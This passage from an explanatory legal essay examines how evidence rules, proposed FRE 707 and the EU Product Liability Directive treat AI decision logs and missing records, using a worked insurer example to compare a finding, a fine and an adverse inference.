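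Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the insurer use that typed reason as a business record if somebody with knowledge made it at or near the time, as a regular practice of the business. The other side can still keep it out by showing that its source or the way the insurer prepared it makes it untrustworthy. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court held a railway's report of its own accident inadmissible because the railway had written it mainly for use in litigation. R-06's reason would be much harder to exclude if R-06 typed it on the morning of the approval rather than after the complaint in December. If the policyholder offers the same text against the insurer, the hearsay rule will rarely keep it out, since a party's own statements are admissible against that party.

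The insurer must still show that the machine-made lines are authentic. Under Rule 901(b)(9), it can do this by describing its logging system and showing that the system produces an accurate result. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person do this by certificate, without appearing in court. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, stresses that such a certificate establishes authenticity but does not assure reliability. The insurer could therefore certify the entry about R-06 and still face the objection that the review screen records approvals wrongly.

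Proposed Rule 707 would add a reliability test for AI output. Its original text, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert but that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. This evidence would have to meet the standards for expert testimony, including sufficient data and reliable methods. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, objected that "machine-generated" would literally include any computer printout.

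In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules narrowed its draft rule to artificial intelligence and added a requirement to notify the other side. The revised draft would ordinarily require a party to provide an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence, though convincing validation tests might suffice in exceptional cases. Under the draft note, judges would also consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A company with no decision log would find it harder to meet these requirements.

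The draft is not law and may never become law. The committee held it back for further study, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), experts at the committee's meeting on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI output from the ordinary use of software. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported on 3 November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

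Even if Rule 707 passes, it would probably not apply to most of a decision log. It might apply to the assistant's conclusion that the policy covers a burst heater, because that resembles an expert's opinion. But the entry the insurer would offer as proof of oversight, "R-06 approved at 10:09:40", is a plain record of an event, so the older rules would still govern it.

### A European presumption against the party that withholds

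Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, doubt can count against the defendant. The directive makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. The 1985 directive still governs older products.

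A claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

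The Directive partly closes the gap this presumption leaves for a manufacturer that never kept a log and so has nothing to disclose. A court must also presume a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The recitals, which explain the Directive's purpose, mention products that lack the means to log their operation where the law requires it. Once the AI Act's logging duties apply, a manufacturer that left out the logging function could face a presumption that its product was defective. However, the recital is about products that cannot log, not about a single lost entry. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume either or both when the claimant shows they are likely.

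The Directive would not help the policyholder whose claim the insurer refused in December, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. It could matter if a heating boiler controlled by an AI system overheated and only the manufacturer had a record of why.

### Three ways to treat a gap

Suppose an insurer's approval log is missing for one hour, and the bank's statement shows that the assistant made three large payments in that hour. Each payment found to lack an approval costs the insurer €50,000. The insurer may have deleted the records because one of the payments had no approval, or the reviewers may have approved all three and the records were lost when a disk failed. The auditor cannot tell which happened.

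| Treatment of the missing hour | Cost if the insurer deleted it | Cost if a disk failed |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | €0 | €0 |
| Separate fine of €10,000 for the gap | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Inference that all three payments lacked approval | €150,000 | €150,000, unless another record shows the approvals |

The dishonest insurer would have paid €50,000 if its log had been intact. If the auditor makes no finding, the insurer saves the whole amount by deleting the log. Declining to make a finding works better in accounting only because the company needs the auditor's approval and does not get it. When a policyholder has to prove that nobody reviewed her claim, the missing hour of the log counts entirely against her.

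A separate fine of €10,000 still leaves the dishonest insurer €40,000 better off. The fine would have to be at least €50,000 to remove the gain, or €100,000 if inspectors noticed only half of such gaps. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches that include its logging duties, so a regulator could set a high enough fine once those duties apply. But the insurer with the failed disk would pay the same fine, and the money would go to the state instead of the policyholder. A fine works best for general carelessness, such as keeping a log that loses entries whenever the office is busy.

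Of the three, only the inference makes deleting records cost more than telling the truth. It also rewards the honest insurer for keeping a second copy of its approvals, which would cut its bill from €150,000 to nothing. Because the inference is harsh on an operator that lost records by accident and has no copy, American federal courts limit it. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court may presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable only if the party that lost it intended to deprive the other side of it. For an accidental loss, the court can order only what is needed to cure the harm to the other side.

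The American rule covers information that a party had and should have preserved for a lawsuit. A company can avoid it by recording less from the start, so an inference from missing records must be paired with a duty to keep them. The inference also gives operators a reason to forge missing entries, because they avoid the €50,000 cost of a missing approval unless somebody discovers the forgery. An outside checkpoint made before the dispute would expose entries added later.

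Claimants can exploit the inference too. If people know that the insurer lost an hour of logs, some may claim that it promised them money in that hour. The Product Liability Directive deals with this by requiring a plausible claim first. The British government is more lenient with subpostmasters whose Horizon records are incomplete or unavailable. They must still show that a shortfall more likely than not occurred, but the Department for Business and Trade's *Fixed sum appeals and Shortfall Evidence processes to launch for postmasters* says that this test may sometimes require less evidence than usual. In October 2026, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* announced an independent review for people whom the scheme had turned down for lack of evidence.

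A workable rule for AI systems would apply when evidence from outside the operator's log, such as the bank's entry for a payment or a message in the policyholder's inbox, suggests that a record is missing. The operator would then have to fill the gap from another record or lose on that point. If the loss was accidental, the operator could earn leniency by reporting the gap within a few days, with the cause and the hours affected. An operator that reports a gap before anyone complains has had little chance to choose which records to lose.
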